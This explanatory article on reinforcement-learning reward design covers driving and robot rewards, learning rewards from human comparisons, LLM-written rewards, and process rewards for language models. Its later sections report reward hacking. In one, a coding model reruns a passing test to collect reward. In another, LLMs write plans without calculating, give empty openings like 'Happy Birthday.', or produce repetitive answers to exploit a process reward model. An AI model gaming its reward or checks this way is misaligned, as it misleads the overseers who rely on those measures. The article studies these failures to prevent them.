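Here $\text{RC}_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step t, so the whole route is worth 100 points. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the reward while the car breaks a minor rule. T is a small penalty for some of the violations that end the episode.

| What the car does | Effect |
|---|---|
| Collides or runs a red light | Episode ends, −1 |
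| Leaves the road, runs a stop sign, strays over 30 metres from the route or stands still for over 90 seconds | Episode ends |
| Drives on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | No reward for progress |
| Drifts from the centre of its lane | Reward falls to zero at the lane marking |
| Speeds | Reward falls to zero at 8 km/h over the limit |
| Is within a second of a predicted collision | Reward halves for the next 50 seconds |
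| Accelerates, brakes or turns too harshly | Reward falls by up to half for the next 50 seconds |

Multiplying rewards has an advantage over adding them, because a stationary car makes no progress and so earns zero, however safe and comfortable it is. For another simulator, Jaeger and colleagues also tried adding rewards for progress, safe spacing, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2. With that sum, a car standing in a safe place earns 11 of every 16 available points.

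### What happened when training was scaled up?

Fast training depends on running many simulators in parallel. To use all that data efficiently, the algorithm needs larger *mini-batches*, the sets of recorded steps that it averages over for each update. Jaeger and colleagues trained five policies in each of four conditions. The driving score below is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction:

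| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's sum of terms | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

Roach's detailed guidance helped with the smaller mini-batch. With the larger one, its cars stood still on many routes and kept earning rewards for position and direction. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but couldn't yet steer.

Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more data removes random variation that would otherwise help the agent escape a poor policy. A simpler explanation may be that the cars trained on Roach's reward needed longer to learn, because the larger mini-batch meant a quarter as many updates if both runs used 10 million samples. However, the simple reward did better under the same conditions.

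After changing the network and giving the car a wider view of traffic, the researchers increased training from 10 million to 300 million samples, which took a week on one server with eight GPUs. The driving score rose from 31 to 64. On the same 36 routes, a planner trained by imitation scored 62 and Roach scored 22. A rule-based planner scored 73, but it had inside information about the traffic situations in the test.

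The 42-point lead over Roach reflects more than the difference in reward, because that version of Roach also used its original settings and far less data. When each reward was used with its better mini-batch size, the gap was only 4 points. The stronger argument for the simple reward is that it kept working as training scaled up.

Results were more mixed in the second simulator, nuPlan. The planner trained with the simple reward scored 91.3 when recorded traffic ignored the car and 90.6 when other cars reacted to it. This was better than any earlier purely learned planner in Jaeger and colleagues' comparison, but slightly below a rule-based planner, which scored 92.8 and 92.1. When they used the sum of four terms as the reward and doubled the training data, the scores rose to 93.9 and 93.1. They can't say how much of the gain came from each change.

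The summed reward probably worked there because nuPlan starts each car at the speed of a human driver, so an untrained car can't settle into standing still. In early tests in CARLA, the same kind of reward made cars stand still. A summed reward can therefore be the better choice when the agent starts in a situation it would otherwise struggle to reach.

### Is this reward really sparse?

The route-completion reward is dense, since the car receives it at every step that makes progress. It also depends on 11 rules and many thresholds. The experiments therefore support using a single source of reward over a weighted sum, but they don't show that a reward given only at the destination would work.

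The reward can also favor risky driving. A car that crashes halfway along a CARLA route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns nothing, so the reward fails the sanity check from Knox and colleagues that compares these two outcomes. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the crash penalty small so that an unskilled car would still try to drive.

Discounting makes the risk larger. Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s on a one-kilometre route and earns 0.1 points per 0.1-second step. At γ = 0.99, the rest of a long route is worth about 10 points, so a collision reduces the return by about 11. Stopping for two seconds delays all later progress and reduces the return by about 1.8. If these were the only terms, stopping would increase the expected return only when it lowered the risk of a collision by at least 17 percentage points.

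An added penalty for coming within a second of a predicted collision corrects much of this, and so provides much of the incentive to drive safely. It halves the reward for the next 50 seconds, so the car loses about 5 points even if it doesn't crash. That makes the two-second stop clearly better than a close call.

The simple reward also had to be changed for nuPlan, where each simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route earlier. Once it had finished, the car lost no reward by crashing, and it drove aggressively. Jaeger and colleagues made 60 of the 100 available points a bonus for surviving, spread evenly over the steps. Standing still for the whole simulation then earns 60 points, more than the roughly 50 earned by crashing halfway.

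### Helping the agent explore without changing its aim

A designer who wants to keep a sparse reward can instead change the agent's experience, for example by starting it from easier positions. The robot with ten fatal choices could start just before the last one, where a random move succeeds one time in four. Once it has learned that move, it can start one choice earlier, where it again has about a one-in-four chance of succeeding. Ten such stages replace a single search with a one-in-a-million chance of success.

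Andrychowicz and colleagues did something similar for the lifting task by starting half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that the arm could learn without this if some of the targets were on the table. Starting an agent partway through a task is easy in a simulator, but with a real robot, someone may have to set up each attempt by hand.

Demonstrations also leave the reward unchanged, as when He and colleagues first trained their pavement model by imitation. The agent starts near behaviour that works, but it may then only refine the demonstrated route and never find a better one.

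A planner could also propose moves for the agent to try, which, with an off-policy algorithm, would change only the experience the agent learns from. *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation* (Luo and Cai, 2025) instead uses a planner to calculate a dense reward. The planner scatters points through the open space of a maze, connects neighbouring points wherever the way is clear, and finds each point's distance to the goal along those connections. As in *GLST*, the agent earns a reward only for getting closer to the goal than ever before, but here the reward is a small fixed amount for each new closest point. The agent also receives its best distance so far as an input.

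Agents trained this way succeeded in nearly all of 200 test trials, even after Luo and Cai blocked some of the doors. Agents with a plain distance reward never succeeded. Luo and Cai argue that their reward preserves the original objective, but it isn't potential-based. The agent gets the same reward for a tiny gain as for a large one, so a winding route past many points can yield more reward than a direct route past a few. A large goal reward discourages this only through discounting, since the agent receives it on both routes.

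*Novelty bonuses* reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar states, without any hint about where the goal is. One version, which Andrychowicz and colleagues tested, pays

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}}$$

for a state that the agent has visited N times. With α = 1, the robot would earn 1 for entering a new cell and 0.1 on its hundredth visit, which is when the bonus only just covers the step penalty. Until then, touring the building can pay better than finishing the trip. Some other versions pay for outcomes that the agent fails to predict, and these can attract it to anything random, such as a screen showing static.

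The bonuses also did little on several hard tasks. In the robot-arm experiments, the count-based bonus made some progress on the sliding task but none on the other two. Luo and Cai tested two other novelty bonuses in their mazes, and neither produced a successful policy. *DISCOVER* (2025) has the agent practise on intermediate goals that the algorithm selects. In its comparison, agents with curiosity bonuses explored fastest but never reached the target, while agents with selected goals reached it fairly quickly.

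### Which reward wins at equal cost?

Most comparisons train agents for the same number of steps with each reward. Agents usually learn faster at first with the dense reward, but the final results vary. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent rotates a crystal to a target orientation. With a penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 100 for reaching the target, it learned more slowly than with a dense reward but reached the same performance by the end. These results are averages of five runs per reward on one type of crystal. In the lava grids, agents trained with the shortest-path potential still clearly outperformed those trained with the sparse reward at the end of training.

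Training with two different rewards can take the same number of steps but different amounts of time. *WoVR* (2026) compares a dense reward, from a large vision-language model that scores a robot's progress, with a sparse reward, from a small network that judges only whether the robot succeeded. The dense reward again gave better results early in training, but final performance was similar. Generating practice episodes took about three times as long with the dense reward, so it would save time only if the robot needed fewer than a third as many episodes. The main experiments in *WoVR* therefore use the sparse reward.

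Whether a dense reward beats a sparse one can depend on whether they are compared after equal numbers of updates or equal training time. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on maths problems in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. A reward for intermediate steps led the sparse reward by 1.5 percentage points after equal numbers of updates, but was 7.8 points behind after equal training time. That dense reward took unusually long to compute, because 91% of the text that the model generated was used to estimate each step's value. A simulator can calculate a navigation robot's distance to the goal with almost no computation, so a progress reward there doesn't have this disadvantage.

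### What decides whether a sparse reward is enough?

Whether a sparse reward is practical depends on the length of the task and the speed of the simulator. If each attempt takes ten seconds and one in a million succeeds, a real robot would need about 116 days on average to succeed once. A simulator that runs 1,000 times as fast would need less than three hours. But if the robot faces 20 fatal choices instead of ten, the odds fall to about one in a trillion, and the fast simulator would need around 350 years. A fast simulator can make a sparse reward practical for a moderately difficult task, but a long task in which any mistake is fatal needs easier starting points, demonstrations or a dense reward.

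Failed attempts also have to be affordable, and a real robot might not survive ten crashes, let alone a million.

Finally, the test for success has to be accurate, especially early in training. Suppose a camera-based test wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, and an untrained robot succeeds in 0.1% of attempts. About ten of every eleven rewards would be for failures, and the robot could learn to produce whatever triggers the false positives. If demonstrations first raised its real success rate to 50%, only about one reward in a hundred would be false.

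## Can the reward be learned, or written by a model, instead of by hand?

Most designers find their rewards by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward that way. They then watched 30 people with training in the field, mostly PhD students, design a reward for a small grid world.

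The grid had food in one corner and water in another, and the agent had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible fed. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every fed step and 0 otherwise would have matched the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants shaped the reward.

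Of the 30 submitted rewards, 16 had the wrong optimal policy in at least one layout of the grid. Eleven of those 16 worked when the food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart, so a designer who tested only the easy layout would have missed the fault.

One participant gave +1 for being fed and not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, +0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. The best policy under this reward was to stand at the water and drink forever. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that happens not to get thirsty on the way earns 2.7 for the walk and about 10 for eating until it gets thirsty, then loses 9 walking back. The round trip earns about 3.7 points in 28 steps, while drinking for 28 steps earns up to 8.4.

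The numbers rank the states sensibly, since being hungry is better than being hungry and thirsty. But the agent adds up rewards over time, so small rewards for staying in a harmless state can total more than a large reward that takes effort to reach. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose numbers by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

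They also found that a reward can work well with one algorithm and fail with another. They retested every reward that participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did clearly better with at least one of these algorithms. "Clearly better" meant a lead of 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes, or four steps per episode, so the 68% partly reflects a low threshold. But some differences were much larger. One participant rejected a reward that gave about 138,000 fed steps with one algorithm and submitted another that gave about 1,000.

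A larger experiment without participants supports the finding. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards at two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8, and for each discount factor ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task. The two rankings were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). All of this comes from one grid world, but a designer who copies another project's weights and changes the discount factor should expect to tune them again.

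### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would make demonstrated behaviour optimal, or close to it. The designer then trains an agent on that reward, hoping the reward will apply more widely than a recorded route would. If the learned reward penalises contact, for example, the robot can avoid a shelf that wasn't there during the demonstration.

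But many rewards fit the same demonstration. Suppose a person steers the robot around a corner in 45 steps, when clipping it would have taken 30 steps and caused one bump. With a step penalty of 0.1, the longer route is best under any collision penalty above 1.5, so the demonstration fits a penalty of 2 as well as one of 2,000. If clipping the next corner saves 25 steps, though, a robot with a penalty of 2 will clip it, while one with a penalty of 2,000 will go around.

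A reward of zero everywhere also fits the demonstrations, because every route is then equally good. The true reward plus any potential-based shaping fits too, because such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The method needs some assumption to choose among the candidates, and you can't tell from the demonstrations alone whether that assumption was right.

Demonstrations can also be impractical to provide for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a person's, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their alternative needs only people who can recognise good behaviour.

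### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A neural network learned to predict a reward for each step that would explain the answers, while the agent trained on the network's current predictions. If R_A and R_B are the total predicted rewards in two clips, the model's probability that a person prefers clip A is

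$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

For example, the robot takes a corner cleanly in clip A and bumps the wall once in clip B. Both clips last ten steps. With a step penalty of 0.1 and a collision penalty of 1, the totals are −1 for A and −2 for B, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. If people choose A 95% of the time, a collision penalty of about 3 fits better.

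The size of the learned penalty depends on how consistently people choose, which isn't quite the same as how bad they think a collision is. If half the viewers fail to notice a light scrape, the network will learn a small penalty for it even if everyone would object to the damage. If people always choose the clip without the collision, a larger penalty always fits their answers better, so another part of the training has to limit it, such as a penalty on large network weights.

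Comparisons also can't determine the overall level of the reward, which matters if the agent can end an episode early. Adding 1 to every step's reward changes the two totals to 9 and 8, but the prediction is still 73%. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to average zero. They trained their agents on episodes that didn't end early, because ending an episode when a robot falls over would have revealed part of the task.

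The method needed little human time. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although the results with human answers come from a single run per task. A one-legged robot also learned repeated backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Writing a reward for a backflip by hand would be much harder.

Some of the success came from shaping supplied by the people comparing clips. In a driving game where a car exploring at random rarely passes another, people tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards passing, which effectively added a progress reward that the designer hadn't written. The agent did better than one trained with a similar algorithm on the game's score. On a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than answers calculated from the true reward, apparently because people were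 asked to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

People judging video clips can't reward behaviour that the clips don't show. Christiano and colleagues removed the original robot tasks' penalty for using too much force at the joints because force isn't visible in a video. A designer who cares about battery use or motor wear would have to add that penalty by hand. Short clips can also mislead people. A robot backing out of a dead end may look worse for two seconds than one pressing towards the goal, so people could teach the robot the same mistake that a straight-line progress reward does.

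The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) notes that researchers generally treat learning from comparisons as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Comparisons can also be combined with demonstrations. An earlier survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), describes a method by Ibarz and colleagues that first trains the agent on demonstrations, then counts every demonstration as better than the agent's own attempts. This should help early in training, but the ranking becomes wrong once the agent outperforms the demonstrator.

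### How an agent exploits a learned reward

A learned reward is most reliable for behaviour similar to the examples it was trained on. As the agent improves, it reaches situations the examples didn't cover, and training pushes it towards those where the predicted reward is too high.

Suppose early clips nearly always look better when the robot is close to a doorway, because only the more successful attempts get that far. The network could learn that being near the doorway is good in itself. Once the robot has learned to get there, it would then earn more by staying than by going through. No early clip shows the robot staying there, so the data doesn't contradict the network's prediction that this is good.

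Christiano and colleagues saw a fault of this kind when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely, because the network had learned only part of the true reward. Collecting comparisons throughout training lets people see such behaviour and rate it lower, but they must be available for as long as the agent is learning.

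### Asking a language model to write the reward

A reward stored in a neural network is hard to inspect. A language model can instead write the reward as ordinary program code, which the designer can read and edit. An influential early system of this kind comes from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, which used GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. The system works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
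2. The system trains an agent on each one and scores it with a *fitness function*, a separate measure of success supplied by the designer.
3. It reports to GPT-4 how the best candidate's fitness and each part of its reward changed during training.
4. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions, and the process repeats for five rounds.

The statistics show which terms had an effect. For example, if a smoothness penalty stays near zero throughout training, GPT-4 can raise its weight or replace it. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the fitness score, average performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

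The resulting rewards matched or beat the hand-written ones on 24 of 29 tasks. Ma, Liang and colleagues trained new agents on each reward for the final comparison, so one lucky training run can't explain the result. But each search chose its reward from 80 candidates using the same fitness function that decided the final scores, and they ran five searches per task. The people who wrote the original rewards may have had far fewer attempts. The result shows that automated search can beat existing hand-written rewards, but not that GPT-4 designs better rewards than people on its first attempt.

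The method also depends on the fitness function, which can be incomplete. In one experiment, instead of using the fitness score, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described in words what to improve. The resulting agent ran a little slower, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the one from the automatic search. Its gait was safer and more stable, which the original score had not sufficiently rewarded.

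### Designing a racing reward without a score

For a race, a good fitness function may be as hard to write as the reward. Sportsmanship is much harder to measure than finishing position, as GT Sophy's designers found when they built its collision penalties by hand. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the fitness function with a model that judged the agents' driving. The only goal they gave the system was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

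In each round, a language model (GPT-4o) wrote ten candidate rewards. A filter discarded five, and the system trained an agent on each of the other five. A second model, GPT-4.1, compared every pair of agents using video and data from the game. It described 15-second clips of the two agents side by side, then chose the better driver from the combined descriptions. The system ranked the agents with the same type of formula that Christiano and colleagues used for clips. A researcher watched the winner and wrote comments, which GPT-4o used to revise the reward in the next round.

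After four rounds, the researchers trained new agents on the final reward for as long as a normal GT Sophy agent. They tested them in four-lap races that began in last place behind 19 of the game's built-in drivers. An agent that spent more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents counted as finishing last. The researchers ran the full system ten times and compared it with two simpler versions:

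| | Full system | One candidate per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within the contact and track limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Runs with a better average finish than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's average distance behind the leader | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy averaged 318 metres behind the leader, and an expert human player averaged 549. A few sentences of feedback per round could produce a reward as good as one that specialists had refined over a long period, although seven of the ten attempts fell short of GT Sophy. The table gives the best of ten attempts for each automated version, which makes them look better in the distance comparison. The test also used one car, one track and no human opponents, so it is weak evidence of how the agents would behave around people. Contact time also doesn't show who caused a collision.

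The human comments seem to have mattered most for clean driving. When the language model instead received another model's description of the agent's behaviour, seven of ten runs exceeded the limits. The judge agreed with human experts on 74% of pairs, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (79%). It relied heavily on the game's data. With video alone, agreement fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing, so this judge would be much less useful for a robot with only a camera recording.

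The filter, which kept the candidates whose rewards best matched the judge's earlier choices, probably didn't help. The researchers found that it needed about 100 choices to do comfortably better than chance, and a run collected only ten per round. Each round of candidates also took as much training as one complete GT Sophy agent, or about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Four rounds therefore needed roughly 40 days of machine time before the final training began.

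### Did the model invent a new kind of reward?

The language model mostly rediscovered familiar terms. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues sorted the contents of 200 generated rewards into categories:

| Term | Share of generated rewards |
|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100% |
| Staying on the track | 100% |
| Forward progress | 100% |
| Smooth driving | 91% |
| Overtaking without contact | 59% |
| Gaining places | 58.5% |
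| Staying near the centre line | 55% |
| Crossing the finish line | 15.5% |

GT Sophy's own reward covers progress, collisions, leaving the track, passing and smooth steering. Staying near the centre line, one of the more common additions, is questionable in a race because the fastest route usually cuts towards the inside of a bend.

The weights varied much more than the terms. When the researchers adjusted only the weights of the generated rewards to match those of their best one, the rewards became almost perfectly correlated. They then retrained agents from two poor runs with adjusted weights. One improved, while the other finished in better positions but had more collisions. The language model could list the things that mattered in a race but was less reliable at setting their weights, which are also often wrong in hand-written rewards.

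### What goes wrong in machine-written rewards?

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied faults in rewards written by a language model. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to write shaping rewards for nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated robot tasks. In DoorKey, one of the MiniGrid tasks, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach the goal.

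The most damaging fault was a reward that the agent could collect at every step. One function gave 0.02 for each forward move, so 50 moves were worth as much as the largest possible task reward. The agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. Another function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step the agent held the key before opening the door. Waiting with the key for 25 steps therefore earned as much as opening the door.

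The model also misunderstood the simulator. For example, it sometimes treated the action numbers as compass directions, when action 0 means "turn left". This fault disappeared when the researchers gave it a complete description of the actions and data.

To repair the rewards, they trained an agent for 500 episodes and checked its mean reward and success rate. A mean reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggered a warning that the agent might be collecting bonuses without doing the task. A mean reward below 0.1 with a success rate below 10% triggered a warning that the shaping might be too weak. The language model then received its old code, the results and any warnings, and wrote a new version. After up to three rounds, they trained a new agent with the final reward for 3,000 episodes. For one DoorKey reward, success in the short tests rose from 29% to 67% and then 78%, and the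 fully trained agent reached 99%.

Average success rates over ten runs varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Task reward only | First machine-written reward | After repair | Hand-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 grid | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| LavaGap | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| FourRooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no shaping. A repair loop that compares shaped rewards only with each other could miss this, so the plain task reward is worth including among the candidates.

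### How much of the gain came from the repair?

The comparison above exaggerates the effect of the repair, because the repair instructions also contained general advice, such as not to add rewards for every step. The model that wrote the first version hadn't received that advice. Wang and colleagues ran a fairer test in which both versions started from the same detailed instructions and the same initial reward:

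| Model | DoorKey, before and after repair | KeyCorridor, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% → 95% | 52% → 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% → 99.9% | 84% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 63% → 78% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The test doesn't establish a useful improvement, but it could easily have missed one, with ten runs each and large variation between them. Telling the model about common mistakes before it writes anything may provide much of the benefit with almost no extra effort.

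Trying several rewards was also competitive with diagnosing and repairing one. With the same number of language-model calls and training episodes, Haiku wrote two candidates, and the system kept the better one, tested two revisions and trained on the best. This reached success rates of 98% on DoorKey and 62% on KeyCorridor, compared with 95% and 47% for the diagnostic repair, but these differences weren't statistically significant either. Trying more than one reward makes sense because, on DoorKey, success rates varied widely between agents trained on different generated rewards (a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points) but hardly at all when the researchers retrained agents on one of those rewards (0.3 points).

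The warnings could do harm when they used the wrong measure of success. Two of the robot tasks had no definition of success, so the system recorded a success rate of zero however well the robot moved. In every round, high rewards triggered the warning about collecting bonuses, and the language model removed useful terms. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, agents trained this way averaged a return of 525, while agents trained on the ordinary reward for the same total number of episodes averaged 882. Correcting the false warning didn't produce a clear improvement, and longer training seems to have mattered more than changing the reward.

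Wang and colleagues didn't require the generated rewards to be potential-based, so any of the bonuses could change the optimal policy. A designer could instead have the language model write only the potential and use fixed code to calculate the shaping reward from it. The agent would then gain nothing overall by walking in circles or waiting with the key, even if the potential had poor weights.

### Someone still has to rank the results

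Even when the reward is automated, someone still has to decide how much a collision matters. Suppose a search produces one robot that completes 95% of its trips and collides on 8%, and another that completes 90% and collides on 1%. If the fitness function counts only completed trips, the search will select the first. The second is better if a collision is more than about 0.7 times as bad as a failed trip, because it avoids seven collisions for every five extra failures. Neither the language model nor the learning algorithm can work out from the simulator how bad a collision is relative to a failed trip.

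People make this judgement when they choose between clips in a comparison, or when they decide how much room to leave around an obstacle in a demonstration. In the Gran Turismo experiment, the limits on contact came from GT Sophy, so the test of the automated rewards still depended on an agent with a hand-written reward.

Most people would find it easier, though, to compare two robots' trips and collisions than to guess whether a collision penalty should be 1 or 5 when the step penalty is 0.1. A separate measure of success can also show that a bonus is sending the agent in circles, provided the measure doesn't just repeat the shaped reward. But it can't show a fault it doesn't measure, such as a robot passing within a millimetre of every shelf without ever colliding.

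## Do step and milestone rewards distort language models too?

A language model that earns reward for good-looking reasoning steps can learn to write more of them without solving the problem, much as a robot can collect progress rewards without reaching its goal.

A language model writes text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one answer. The episode ends when the model finishes or reaches a length limit. A model with tools can write a command, such as a web search, and the tool's output then becomes part of the text.

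DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, describes a simple version of this training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. An answer earned a reward for a correct final result and another, with equal weight, for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The learning algorithm, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

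$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the tokens in that answer more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format, $A_i$ is about +1.7 for each correct answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. The format reward has no effect in that case, because all 16 answers received it.

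### How the signals correspond

| Robot | Language model | What the model may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step penalty | Penalty for each token or turn | To stop before solving the problem |
| Progress reward | Score for each reasoning step | To write extra steps that score well |
| Checkpoint reward | Bonus for a tool call or a passed test | To repeat the call or the test |

Suppose a language model that writes code gets a reward of 1 for submitting a working program and 0.1 each time a test passes. By running the same passing test 20 times, it can collect 2, twice the reward for finishing. A checkpoint reward has the same flaw if the agent collects it every time it crosses the checkpoint.

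Step rewards for language models differ from those for robots in several ways. A simulator can measure how far a robot is from its goal, but nobody has a similar way to measure how far a model is from a proof. Designers therefore often train a second network, a *process reward model*, to score each step, and the language model can exploit that network's mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that rewarding plausible steps may teach a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable.

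A language model also starts with far more skill than an untrained robot. R1-Zero began with a 15.6% success rate on AIME 2024, a maths competition. At that rate, a group of 16 answers has about a 93% chance of including at least one correct answer, so the algorithm usually has something to learn from. But on a problem with a 0.1% success rate, the chance falls to 1.6%.

Discounting, which limited the value of circling for some of the robots, may not protect language models either, because GRPO as DeepSeek used it has no discount factor. A model that takes a wrong step in a proof can also notice the mistake and go back, unlike a robot that has crashed. A penalty for every wrong step could discourage the model from trying ideas that might fail.

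### Adding up step scores

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained three models with up to 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 maths problems. They treated each paragraph of an answer as one step and scored it with a process reward model trained on human judgements of individual reasoning steps. The usual method credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps.

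In one nine-step answer, the first three steps planned the solution and the other six carried it out, with mistakes. The first step received a credit of +2.54 because the high scores for planning outweighed the low scores for the mistakes. The fifth step, which contained the first mistake, received −1.07. Training on such credits makes planning more likely and faulty calculation less likely, so a model can improve its score by planning without calculating. Cheng and colleagues show one such answer, which lists seven stages for evaluating a trigonometric expression, ending with adding up the results, but never puts in any numbers.

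They replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, and later steps receive zero. The training code uses a smooth approximation that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores. The idea came from a common way of choosing among finished answers, which ranks each answer by its worst step.

Here is an invented answer with two planning steps and a wrong calculation:

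| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.7 = +1.0 | −0.7 |
| More detailed plan | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

When the step rewards are summed, both planning steps get positive credit even though the answer is wrong. Another planning step with a reward of 0.9 would raise the total from 1.0 to 1.9 but leave the minimum at −0.7, since adding a step can never raise a minimum.

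However, leaving out a step can raise the minimum. If the model stops after the two plans, the minimum rises to 0.8, which is higher than that of a correct solution whose weakest step scores 0.3. Adding a reward of 1 for the correct final answer brings the correct solution to 1.3, above the 0.8 for stopping early. With the sum, no fixed reward for the answer is large enough, because the model can always write more plans.

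### What the minimum improved

With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, even when the model also received rewards for correct answers. By step 80, the average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. These are the results for the largest maths model, with a second average that leaves out AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 problems:

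| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| Correct answers only | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Step scores only, minimum | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Step scores, plus answer checks on a tenth of problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

Most of the combined reward's lead comes from nine extra correct answers on AMC23. The gain in learning speed looks more substantial. Models trained with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to match the answer-only model's accuracy on another benchmark, although that figure doesn't include the time spent computing the step scores.

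Without answer checks, the minimum also only delayed exploitation. At around step 270, the model began to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gave these harmless openings high scores without taking into account that no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that used step scores alone. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems prevented it in the main runs. In the invented example, a reward that applies to one problem in ten would add only 0.1 on average, too little to make solving the problem the higher-reward option, so the arithmetic doesn't fully explain why so few checks were enough.

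Models can exploit answer checks too. In another run, with the step scores doubled, the model produced long, repetitive answers that the checker still marked correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Marking answers wrong when a detector found repetition did little to help, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

Another way to combine step scores can favour short answers from the start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* rewards each step with the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct, which is negative for any uncertain step. Ten steps at 95% each total −0.51, but one step at 70% scores −0.36. A model could therefore gain by skipping the working or packing it into one step.

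### Why DeepSeek rewarded only outcomes

DeepSeek tried a process reward model and abandoned it for three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, *DeepSeek-R1* calls reward hacking inevitable once a learned model supplies the scores, and retraining that model to keep up would take more computing power and complicate the training.

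R1-Zero's results show that step scores weren't necessary. Its AIME success rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer and included more checking and backtracking, without any reward for those habits. Step scores might still have helped, since DeepSeek gives no measurements for its failed attempt and says the failure doesn't prove the approach can't work. DeepSeek's main model, with 671 billion parameters, was also far larger than the ones Cheng and colleagues trained.

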